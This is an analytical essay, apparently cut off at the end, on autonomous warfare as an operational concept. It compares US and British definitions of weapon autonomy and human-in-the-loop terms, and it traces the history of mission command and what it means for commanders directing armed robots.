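# Autonomous warfare as an operational concept: human decision, machine autonomy and tempo

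## What autonomous warfare means and the terms it rests on

Autonomous warfare is a way of fighting in which human and robotic forces act on authority a commander delegated beforehand, without step-by-step direction. The term is new and people use it loosely. Some use it to mean war in which machines find and strike targets by themselves. Others use it to emphasize the human commander, who can make more decisions and act sooner because machines do part of the work. The US Department of Defense adopted the term in late 2025, when it set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and it now plans a military command for autonomous warfare.

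Suppose an army captain commands a company of about a hundred soldiers and a dozen armed robots. Her orders are to stop a column of enemy tanks from crossing a river before dark, and she has sent six of the robots to the north bridge. Then jamming cuts her radio, so she can no longer reach headquarters, call the robots back or see through their cameras. Her lookouts on a ridge watch the tanks turn towards the south bridge.

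If her army practises mission command, under which a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate, the captain can now send soldiers to the south bridge without asking anyone. If it reserves such changes for headquarters, she has to wait. The robots are limited by their design and by what she authorised before the link failed. The US Department of Defense's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires such weapons to complete their engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so has to break off or get further input from its operator, and here no input can reach it. If the south bridge lies outside the robots' area, they have to let the tanks go, though under mission command the captain may still follow.

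### Concept, command and control

An operational concept is a statement of how a force intends to fight, written before the military settles its doctrine, organisation and equipment. For the company at the river, it would set how many robots one captain should have, what she may authorise them to do out of her reach, and what everybody does when the radio fails. Doctrine comes later and is the body of principles that a force teaches and expects its members to apply with judgement. The US Army published AirLand Battle, its plan for fighting Soviet forces in depth, as a concept in 1981 and made it doctrine in a field manual the following year. Strategy sits above both and connects military means to the political aims of a war. A weapon is just one of the things a concept puts to use, so a country could buy thousands of autonomous drones and still fight in a thoroughly centralised way. Much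 of the public argument about autonomous warfare is about weapons rather than concepts.

The military term "command and control" covers two different things. Command is the authority to decide and direct, together with responsibility for the result. Control is the means by which a commander monitors, limits and corrects what a force does. With the radio link broken, the captain still commands the six robots at the north bridge, in the sense that she sent them and will answer for what they hit, but her only remaining control is whatever limits she set before they left. Headquarters is in much the same position towards her.

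The word "control" is disputed in arms policy. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, noted that the Pentagon had deleted several references to control when it revised its directive that year, including a phrase about losing control of a system to unauthorised parties. A defence official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. Human Rights Watch would have kept the word because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act. The captain's trouble suggests that Human Rights Watch has a point, since she can judge that the robots ought to stop but cannot stop them.

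### Kinds of machine, and the human in the loop

The Pentagon sorts armed machines by the part a person plays in choosing targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". Academic writers more often describe a decision "loop". A human in the loop must approve each use of force, a human on the loop can interrupt it, and a human out of the loop can do neither. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the two sets of terms. The last column below follows from the definitions, but a real machine might also have a built-in rule to fly home or shut down.

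| Kind of system | Who selects the target | Loop term | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | A person, who also drives or flies the machine | In | The machine cannot carry on the fight |
| Semi-autonomous | A person; the machine may track, time the shot and home in | In | It can finish an attack on a target already selected |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The machine, while a person can step in | On | It can go on attacking, and nobody can step in |
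| Autonomous, unsupervised | The machine | Out | It carries on within its preset limits |

This kind of supervision is possible only while the radio link works. That may be one reason the US definition treats supervised systems as a type of autonomous weapon rather than as an intermediate category.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to draw in practice than in the table. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive's wording leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt them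 one at a time. If the swarm's attacks then violate the laws of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

The hardware alone also doesn't determine a weapon's category. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships, changes category depending on its mode. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track.

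In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) cites the Phalanx as one reason to give up the loop vocabulary altogether. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he points out that the words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in it. He objects that the phrase suggests continuous oversight, which ordinary guided missiles do not have either. It also blurs the commander's decision to use force at all with the choice of this target at this moment. The captain made the first decision when she sent the robots out. The loop terms remain useful for the narrower purpose of describing whether any person makes the second.

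The political scientist Elinor Sloan draws the lines differently. In a chapter of *Robotics and Military Operations* (2018), edited by Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal, she places robots on a scale from remote-controlled through semi-autonomous to autonomous, based on how open their choices are. A semi-autonomous robot carries out preprogrammed actions without outside control, while a fully autonomous one could choose its own goal and adapt to unforeseen situations. By that standard, a cruise missile that searches for, evaluates and attacks a target within preprogrammed constraints is only semi-autonomous. Under the Pentagon's test, the same missile could count as autonomous if no operator had selected the target. People can therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether anyone has ever fielded an autonomous one.

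### Two uses of one name

"Autonomous warfare" usually means war that machines fight without continuous human direction. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe it as very large numbers of unmanned machines with autonomy at two levels. The first is the platform itself, a drone or ground robot that receives a goal and works out its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The second, which they call orchestration, is software that merges intelligence feeds into a common picture, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of machines. They expect that such software will eventually also select targets and the weapons to use on them. In their view, "truly autonomous networked warfare"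 exists only when both levels work.

The practical argument for orchestration is that it saves labour. CSIS estimates that one strike by a small first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including the pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and the commander who approves the attack. Bondar and Mande think nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that the V2U can already perceive, select and attack targets without an operator.

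The distinction between the two levels matters to the captain when the link fails. The robot keeps the autonomy on its own platform but loses any orchestration that runs on a server at headquarters, and if it depended on that orchestration for targets, it has none. The two levels also raise different legal questions. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, and CSIS wants the new definition to cover the directing software as well as the munition, arguing that the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software.

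The Pentagon uses the term more broadly, for something closer to a purchasing programme. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to field drones in large numbers. The group started with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. By the autumn of 2026, a new portfolio office for unmanned systems had taken over its supervision, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In October, Derrick Anderson, an assistant secretary of defense, announced that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare inside US Special Operations Command was absorbing the group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, which cites the trade publication Breaking Defense. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous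 Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the task force's work as operational testing, training and deployment.

All of this is meant to lead to the Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. The command is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 1, 2027 for its first working capability and quotes its approved mission, which is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by building affordable unmanned systems in quantity, adapting them quickly and "winning the cost exchange", that is, making the enemy spend more than it costs to attack him. The mission as quoted does not cover who may decide what. Its term "unmanned" would also include a drone that a pilot flies by remote control from start to finish.

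The second use of the name concerns what a commander with such machines is free to decide and able to do, rather than the machines themselves. This use is rarer, and the idea more often goes by other names. Scale AI, a technology company, speaks of "agentic warfare", in which AI agents work through incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders at every level. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report from Bloomberg, says that in June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised commanders a network of AI agents that would bring them better information faster and keep human judgement at the centre of targeting. Hegseth has expressed a similar idea in talking of moving "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, but he meant decisions about what to buy.

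Either of these two uses can apply without the other. An army could give its robots wide latitude and its captains none, while a distant headquarters and its software made all the important choices. Another could give its captains wide latitude but equip them only with remotely piloted drones. As an operational concept, autonomous warfare is the proposal that latitude for machines and latitude for commanders should grow together.

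### Two neighbouring ideas

Network-centric warfare is an older, related concept that Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out in 1998 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They argued that connecting a force's sensors, commanders and weapons in one network gives everyone the same picture, lets units coordinate from the bottom up, and makes the whole force act faster. Autonomous warfare keeps the emphasis on speed and on initiative at low levels. But a network-centric force loses the source of its advantage when the radio fails, whereas autonomous warfare is supposed to leave both the captain and her robots with enough authority to carry on. In practice the two overlap a good deal, and the orchestration layer that CSIS describes looks rather like network-centric warfare with more capable software.

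"Intelligentized warfare" is the Chinese military's name for the kind of war it expects to follow mechanised war and "informatized" war, which relies on networks and information. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. The term is broader than an operational concept because it is a theory of how war as a whole is changing, and Chinese writers extend it to logistics, cyber operations and shaping how an enemy thinks. It also belongs to a different command tradition. The People's Liberation Army has long favoured centralised command under Communist Party supervision, and its own newspapers have complained for years about officers who cannot assess a situation or make a decision. It might therefore use AI to compensate for weak junior commanders, or to direct them more closely, at least as readily as to give them more freedom.

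### The concept's three claims

Autonomous warfare rests on three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two were true. The first is that machines extend commanders' autonomy, so that a captain with a dozen robots can decide and attempt more without asking first. The second is that machines raise tempo, the rate of a force's action relative to the enemy's. US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it, says in passages published by NDTV that AI will shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it and "increase the tempo of operations". The third is that humans stay in control despite both changes. The Pentagon's statements on this differ. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the revised doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring"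 and says that completely autonomous systems may become necessary.

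## Autonomy in commanders and autonomy in machines

People who expect machines to extend commanders' autonomy are using the word for two things that seem rather different. An officer's autonomy is mainly her superior's permission to decide certain matters without asking. A machine's autonomy is the ability to carry out a function, such as finding a route or picking a target, without further human input. If these are the same property, a commander can divide it among soldiers and robots in much the same way, but if they are separate, an increase in one need not affect the other.

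### The US and British tests

Writing about unmanned aircraft in *The Concept of Autonomy and the Changing Character of War*, the Norwegian lieutenant colonel Birkeland (2018) sorted definitions of machine autonomy into two schools. In the American view, as he described it, a system is autonomous if it can operate without human input. NATO's wording at the time distinguished processes by who started them. A process on a drone was automatic if the crew had to start it, and autonomous if it could run without the crew starting it or stepping in. In both cases, the process could be entirely predefined.

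The British definition was much harder to meet. A system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and to use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action. Birkeland noted that any human operator needs the same grasp of a superior's intent. The system could not depend on human oversight, though a human might still be watching. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. A robot gun that patrols a fence and fires at anything warm would meet the American definition but not the British one.

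The strictness of the British definition mattered politically. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a House of Lords committee, Enemark pointed out that the broader definition covers some existing weapons, while the British one seemed to cover only systems controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI. He presumed that the Ministry of Defence meant the latter when it said that it did not operate or plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons. If so, the promise ruled out very little. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the same committee, Watts supported two complaints about the phrase on higher intent, that it set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar and that it departed from the definitions many other states used.

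Britain has since abandoned the definition. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 welcomed some flexibility in a new ministry paper on human-machine teaming. The government later dropped the language about higher intent and said it would be unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*. The ministry also withdrew the doctrine publication containing the old definition, as Watts told the Lords. The current rules, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), call for "meaningful human control" exercised through that involvement. Under these rules, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, so the ministry will not list acceptable and unacceptable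 systems.

British ministers have gone on using the old vocabulary. According to Forces News, the defence minister James Cartlidge told Parliament that Britain had no "fully autonomous" weapons and did not intend to build any. Without the old definition, it is hard to tell what he was ruling out. The UK Ministry of Defence (2023) instructs its doctrine writers to use a term's dictionary meaning first and to turn to NATO's terminology database only if the dictionary meaning is inadequate. The dictionary meaning of "autonomous" is self-governing, which no army wants in a weapon. NATO's entry, quoted in Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, describes a system that works without outside intervention and within programmed parameters, "based on acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". This definition is closer to the old British test than the drone definition in Birkeland's article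 was.

The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 returns to the older idea of distinguishing systems by whether a human or a machine starts the process. As NDTV reported, it contrasts present practice, "in which a human initiates actions", with future systems in which AI initiates them. There is still no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

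### Task, relation and sophistication

Much of this disagreement arises because people are measuring different things. Williams and Scharre each wrote a chapter on this confusion in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume they edited for NATO in 2015. Scharre argues that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the task the machine does by itself, the machine's relation to the person in charge, and the sophistication of its decision-making. The loop terms describe the second. The third ranges from a tripwire to a robot that taught itself to walk.

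A machine's complexity, the human supervision it receives and the task it performs can vary independently. A toaster and a landmine are about equally simple, and nobody supervises either once it is on, but they do very different jobs. A self-driving car may choose its own lanes and route while the passenger still chooses the destination. In *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre, speaking for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told diplomats that the task was the most important of the three. He said an autonomous weapon need not be very intelligent, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played by itself without being aware of anything.

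The American and British tests of autonomy measure largely different things. Under the American test, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, regardless of its sophistication. The British test was almost entirely about sophistication, so a weapon can correctly pass one and fail the other. Williams goes further and would replace the phrase "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions", since every military system has people somewhere in it. He also thinks the much-debated line between "automatic" and "autonomous" is almost irrelevant to the practical problem of how much human control to keep.

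The same scheme fits officers. When a colonel gives a lieutenant more freedom, he hands over more tasks and steps in less often, but the lieutenant's sophistication does not change. For people, then, "more autonomy" nearly always refers to task and relation. Everyone takes the lieutenant's judgement for granted, but a machine's judgement is the part of its autonomy most open to doubt.

### The case for a single property

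Brian Michelson, who retired from the US Army after a 30-year career, argued in an essay for The Strategy Bridge, an online journal, that soldiers and armed robots can hold autonomy on much the same terms. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. In a military force, autonomy is freedom to act within limits that a superior has delegated.
2. Officers and soldiers hold this freedom by delegation.
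3. Machines can hold it by delegation too.
4. So the autonomy of an officer and the autonomy of a machine differ only in degree.

Michelson's best evidence is that commanders already limit every soldier's autonomy, widening or narrowing it according to the mission, the subordinate's ability, the risk and the number of civilians nearby. Air defence crews have set phrases for these limits. As Michelson explains them, "weapons hold" means a crew may fire only when fired upon, "weapons tight" that it may fire at targets it has positively identified as enemy, and "weapons free" that it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. He sees no reason a commander could not give a robot the same three settings.

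For military purposes, the only useful definition of autonomy is probably freedom within delegated limits. Such freedom looks like the opposite of autonomy in Kant's sense, one of the general meanings Williams lists, in which an agent acts on principles of its own choosing. But Kant's sense would exclude every soldier as well as machines. Birkeland observes that no unit stands outside the chain of command and that nobody in it may decide on life and death at their own discretion.

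The word "freedom" is ambiguous, though, because it can mean either permission or ability. An officer or a drone may be able to attack a bridge without being permitted to do so. Just Security argues that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on "the choice to let it" act on its own, and gives the example of the Altius, which can reportedly do more than its users allow. This lends some support to Michelson, because the usual definitions compare an officer's permissions with a robot's abilities, which makes the two kinds of autonomy seem further apart than they are.

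Officers hold most of their freedom by delegation, but not the freedom to refuse. A soldier who receives a plainly unlawful order has a duty to disobey it, and that duty comes from law and conscience, so a commander cannot take it away. A machine has no comparable freedom. Its defenders can reply that engineers could build refusals in, for example by programming a robot not to fire at any building on a protected list. The Pentagon's rule on breaking off engagements already works this way.

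A machine's built-in refusal is a decision someone made earlier about a case they foresaw, whereas a soldier can also refuse an order that nobody foresaw. Some might still prefer the machine, because frightened or angry soldiers often obey orders they should refuse, while a robot would apply its short list of refusals every time. The robot may well cause fewer deaths, but its refusal would still differ from a soldier's. Armies are also unlikely to want a machine that can refuse as a soldier does, since Schraagen expects commanders to reject any weapon that governs itself because they could not predict or trust it.

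Much delegated authority requires very little understanding of an order's purpose. A sentry with orders to stop anyone without a pass can do the job without knowing what is in the building, and a gun crew under "weapons tight" needs to recognise enemy aircraft and not much else. Machines can do work like that, and have done it for decades. The usual objection to delegating authority to machines, that they do not understand what an order is for, is therefore weaker than it sounds.

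The objection is stronger when the limits and instructions no longer cover the situation and only the purpose can guide action. When the tanks turned south, the captain at the river knew that her orders were about the tanks rather than the north bridge. Her robots had only an area and a type of target. Software may be narrowing this difference. Scale AI describes AI agents that would "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps. The old British definition required much of this, and the standard its critics thought unattainable is probably closer now. If so, understanding of purpose is a matter of degree, as the argument for a single property requires. Testing would remain a problem. Birkeland warned that nobody could check every function of a fully autonomous system or get it to make the same decision every time. A commander can't do this with a lieutenant either, but has usually watched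 him train and make mistakes.

The other objection is that a machine cannot answer for what it does. Michelson replies that commanders could never delegate responsibility. US Army regulations hold a commander responsible for everything the command does or fails to do, whoever or whatever did it. He imagines an AI-controlled helicopter that mistakes a crowded site for a target and kills dozens of civilians, then asks readers to replace the helicopter with an AC-130U gunship. The scenario then describes the American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. He says the military already has investigators and procedures for such disasters and could extend them to robots.

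This shows that there would be somebody to blame, but not that the delegation is of the same kind. According to Michelson, an investigation can lead to the removal of leaders, criminal charges, changes to institutions or equipment, and sometimes exoneration. Investigators can look at the crew as well as the commander if people flew the aircraft, but if software flew it, the only one of these outcomes that applies to the aircraft itself is a change of equipment. A robot that goes beyond its settings has malfunctioned, whereas a court can punish a lieutenant who exceeds his authority.

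Human and machine autonomy therefore differ only in degree in ability and latitude, and a commander can treat a robot's limits much as she treats a platoon's. The difference is more than one of degree in answerability and refusal. When a commander delegates to a machine, she bears more of the responsibility because there are no human subordinates to share it.

### Four cases

Both tests were written for machines, but applying them to people as well brings out what each one measures.

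A fighter pilot may fly with a list of approved targets, a required level of certainty and a limit on expected civilian harm. Birkeland says that such a pilot operates autonomously "in many respects". He would be autonomous under the old British test, since he understands the mission and chooses how to carry it out. Under the American test, however, he is the human equivalent of a semi-autonomous weapon if others selected every target on his list. He is autonomous only on a mission where he may attack whatever hostile aircraft he finds.

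A platoon that has lost contact with its headquarters passes both tests easily, because it can find and attack the enemy unaided and its leader knows what the company commander wanted. But neither test covers whether the leader may act, which is what he most needs to know. In an army that expects him to wait for orders, he lacks the authority to use the platoon's abilities.

A ship's automatic gun defence, such as the Phalanx or Goalkeeper, is autonomous by the American definition when it runs in automatic mode, even with a sailor supervising, but it fails the British test completely. Schraagen notes that engineers developed both guns in the 1970s without any AI. Operators set minimum and maximum values for measures such as a target's speed and angle of approach, and the gun fires at anything within those limits, including friendly targets. Even so, a witness told a UK Parliament committee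 that one "could have almost full autonomy" when a ship defends itself in an obvious battle, because the laws of war are fairly simple to apply there. Armies give officers more latitude as they show more judgement, but machines have so far had the most latitude in jobs that require the least judgement.

The fourth case is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Israel's Harpy has hunted enemy radars this way since the early 1990s. It too passes the American test and fails the British one, but it operates in a more open and uncertain environment than the ship's gun. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* would reserve "autonomous" for machines that face an open environment, a very large range of options or considerable uncertainty. The Harpy has few options, since it looks for one kind of signal, but it may search a wide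 area far from the people who launched it, and nobody can be sure what else will be near the radar.

Schraagen tests the last two cases against several more definitions and finds all of them unsatisfactory. Some are very strict. Taddeo and Blanchard, two ethicists of technology, define an autonomous weapon as one that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, and the engineer David Kaber reserves "autonomy" for agents that can survive in their environment, work independently and set their own goals. Neither the gun nor, according to Schraagen, any other current weapon meets these definitions, so armies would have many weapons classed only as "highly automated" that are just as deadly. The American definition is broad enough to include the gun and the Harpy, but Schraagen objects that it draws a superficial distinction between a guided missile, for which a person picks the specific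 target, and a loitering munition, for which a person programs the class of target.

Schraagen's solution is "bounded autonomy", by analogy with the economist Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. Simon argued that people reason with simplified models because the world is too complicated for them. Schraagen says machines likewise act autonomously only within a simplified version of their environment and within limits that people have set. He calls the machine's capacity to select and engage targets platform autonomy. It operates within mission autonomy, the separate capacity to decide what the machine should do and under which constraints. Mission autonomy belongs to humans, often hundreds of them.

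The nesting is useful, but Schraagen infers too much from it when he concludes that loitering munitions are "in fact under human control" because people programmed their target parameters. By that reasoning a landmine is also under human control, since somebody chose how much pressure would set it off. Programming limits a weapon in advance but doesn't ensure that anybody can correct it afterwards.

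### Whether one falls as the other rises

Officers and machines mostly decide different things, so giving a decision to a machine does not always take one from a person. Within a single task it does: if the munition picks the radar to attack, the officer does not. A commander's latitude over aims, priorities and risks might be called command autonomy, while functional autonomy is a machine's latitude over a particular job within a plan. The table below combines the two, using "human autonomy" for the freedom of the commander on the spot and "machine autonomy" for the machine's capacity to select targets without further input.

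| | Low machine autonomy | High machine autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human autonomy** | A remotely piloted drone whose crew strikes only targets that others have designated | A battery that must launch loitering munitions into an area headquarters has drawn, where the munitions choose among the radars they find |
| **High human autonomy** | A platoon with rifles, cut off from orders and free to act on its commander's intent | A captain who sends armed robots to a bridge, sets their area and targets, and may change her plan without asking |

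The top left cell resembles American drone operations in Afghanistan. Schraagen writes that the pilots operated the aircraft but "the customer" designated the targets. Upgrading the drone to choose its own targets would move the operation to the right without giving the crew more freedom. If the crew instead had authority to pick targets, the operation would move down and the drone would stay the same. All four cells are possible, so human autonomy need not fall as machine autonomy rises. The table can't show which cell armies will end up in, and a headquarters that can see and direct every robot might well take decisions away from its subordinates.

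### Agency shared between person and machine

The table also depends on being able to tell the person's part in a decision from the machine's. Bode (2025) disputes that this is possible in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. She prefers the term "agency", the ability to make choices and act, to "control". She argues that when people work with AI, agency is distributed between them and arises from their interaction, so studying either side alone will miss it. She places these interactions on a spectrum, from those with more room for human agency to those with more room for the machine's.

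Bode's main example is decision-support software, which may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend what to do. It lets staff search more data than they could ever read, but its output often lacks the context needed to understand human behaviour. American and British military writing tends to treat such software as a tool that leaves humans to do what they do best and handles the rest. Bode answers that using machine strengths to make up for human weaknesses also creates new weaknesses, for instance because people are bad at staying vigilant while a machine does the work.

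Suppose the captain's tablet offers her three ranked plans for holding the river, and she picks the top one in 20 seconds. Her authority and her robots' capabilities haven't changed, so she stays in the bottom right cell of the table. But the software had already discarded every plan she didn't see, using criteria its designers chose. Bode's account describes this shift, which the table doesn't show.

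Bode and Schraagen start from much the same fact, that people shape a machine's behaviour long before anyone uses it, but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Schraagen thinks this earlier work keeps the machine within limits, while Bode sees it as one reason why human and machine agency can't be cleanly separated. Bode seems right about how decisions come about, but responsibility is not divided between human and machine in the same way. Under the regulation Michelson cites, the captain would answer for the whole result, including the part the software shaped.

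## Mission command and the two meanings of initiative

The captain at the river is allowed to follow the tanks south because her army decided, long before the battle, that an officer in her position can depart from an order that no longer makes sense. Armies adopted mission command because the person who sees the situation is usually not the person who wrote the order. Her colonel wrote the order before the tanks turned, and he cannot reach her to change it.

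### Auftragstaktik

Prussian officers began working on this problem after Napoleon crushed their army at Jena in 1806. According to *Mission Command* (2019), the manual for the U.S. Army's current version of the approach, the reformers realised that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better to a sudden threat or opening if he could decide for himself. Over several decades this grew into Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics". A commander gave his subordinate a goal, the resources to reach it and a deadline, and the subordinate planned the rest. The army expected the subordinate to act on what he saw, even if that went against earlier instructions.

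Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, gave the idea its best-known justification. He thought nobody could plan with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, because every major battle created a new situation. He also thought a commander who kept intervening gained very little, because he spoiled work that belonged to others and took on more than he could finish. Colonel Mark Boone, in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), quotes Moltke's 1869 rule that the higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders should be. After wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the army wrote these ideas into its drill regulations of 1888.

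Boone stresses that Auftragstaktik was much more than a way of writing orders. Recruits were introduced to it in basic training, and officers worked under it throughout their careers. Their superiors expected and corrected mistakes but did not tolerate indecision. During the First World War, the Germans extended the approach in the elastic defence of 1916 and the assault tactics of 1918.

American officers had similar habits well before they borrowed the German word. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources. He left Sherman "free to execute" the work in his own way, though he asked to see Sherman's plan as soon as possible. Under the Army's 1905 field regulations, an order should not "trespass on the province of the subordinate", and under its 1941 operations manual, doing nothing would draw harsher criticism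 than an error of judgement.

### How the United States adopted it

The modern American version of mission command dates from the years after Vietnam, when the Army again focused on how to fight the Soviet Union in Europe. Generals William DePuy and Donn Starry studied how German units had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front, as War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) recounts. According to the U.S. Army's *AirLand battle emerges*, the Army distributed 176,000 copies of DePuy's 1976 operations manual because he wanted new doctrine to change everything from training to equipment.

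The 1982 edition of the U.S. Army's *FM 100-5* made AirLand Battle official doctrine. Its preface combined flexibility and speed with "mission orders, initiative among subordinates, and the spirit of the offense". The U.S. Army's *Outthinking Adversaries* lists the doctrine's four tenets as initiative, depth, agility and synchronisation. Initiative and synchronisation are in tension, since a subordinate who acts without asking may upset everyone else's timing. Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, still regards AirLand Battle as one of the best organising principles the Army has had.

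In 1987 Nelsen, in *Auftragstaktik*, asked whether the Army should formally adopt something like the German concept, and argued that it meant far more than the mission orders in the 1982 and 1986 manuals. The Marine Corps went further than the Army in *Warfighting*, the manual it issued in 1989 and revised in 1997, which made manoeuvre warfare its official philosophy. Manoeuvre warfare aims to break an enemy's cohesion through fast, unexpected action rather than to destroy his forces piece by piece. It depends on decentralised command because Marines cannot act this way if each unit stops to ask permission.

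In April 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published a white paper urging every service to adopt mission command. He wrote that it rested on understanding, intent and trust. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), issued the following month, replaced the term "command and control" with "mission command". This caused trouble because the new term referred at once to a philosophy, a staff function and a system of people and equipment. General Townsend, quoted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", and that some saw a large gap between what it should be and what happened.

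The 2019 edition was meant to fix this by bringing back "command and control" as the general term and keeping "mission command" for one approach to it. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, presented the change as a lesson of the years since 2012. The 2019 edition still appears to be in force. The U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from March, lists it beside a 2025 edition of the main operations publication.

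The 2019 manual ties mission command to "unified land operations", but the Army's operational concept is now multidomain operations, according to Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026). In a new 46-page guide on how the Army fights, the battle opens with attacks on the enemy's command posts, sensors and communications. American units are also expected to keep functioning when the enemy hits back, so the captain's dead radio would be a fairly ordinary event.

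### The seven principles

The 2019 manual rests mission command on seven principles.

| Principle | What it means | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Commanders, soldiers and units can do their jobs to standard | The colonel has watched her company hold a crossing in training |
| Mutual trust | Superiors and subordinates are confident that they can rely on each other | She expects him to back her if a sensible decision goes wrong |
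| Shared understanding | People at each level have a common picture of the situation, the problem and the purpose | Both know that the tanks matter more than either bridge |
| Commander's intent | A short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state | No enemy tank is across the river at dark |
| Mission orders | Orders that state the result and leave the method open | "Stop the column", with nothing about where to put the robots |
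| Disciplined initiative | The duty to act within the intent when orders no longer fit | She sends soldiers to the south bridge without asking |
| Risk acceptance | Weighing dangers and accepting those that the mission justifies | She leaves the north bridge thinly held |

Commander's intent is the most useful of the seven once a plan fails. From it, the captain knows what she may do and where she must stop. According to the manual, it should be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the written order. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma, said he never wrote a whole operation order during the war but always drafted the statement of intention himself. Ryan, in *Initiative and Intent*, found that armies have put more weight on such statements whenever they favoured decentralised command. That makes sense, because someone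 who will receive detailed instructions hardly needs an intent statement.

Risk acceptance also has a limit. The manual distinguishes a risk from a gamble, which is a decision to endanger the force without reasonable information about the outcome. The captain would have been gambling if she had stripped the north bridge on a hunch, but her lookouts can see the tanks turning, so she is taking a risk.

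Under mission command, commanders are supposed to adjust how much freedom they give subordinates according to the unit's training, the enemy, the legal and ethical ambiguity, and several other factors. Breaching a minefield or landing troops by helicopter needs close timing, so the manual calls for tighter control there. A pursuit offers much more room for initiative. Even in a tightly controlled operation, subordinates have a duty to deal with unexpected problems.

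Competence, trust and shared understanding also take years to build. In *Auftragstaktik*, Česūnas, a Lithuanian major who trains officers, says he thinks schools can teach mission command, and disagrees with sceptics who say that only people raised in a culture that embraces it can practise it. But for more than 20 years his own academy mostly tested cadets on repeating manuals word for word, and did not encourage quick decisions. An army could publish all seven principles of mission command and still produce officers who lose radio contact and wait for it to return instead of acting.

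### Disciplined and operational initiative

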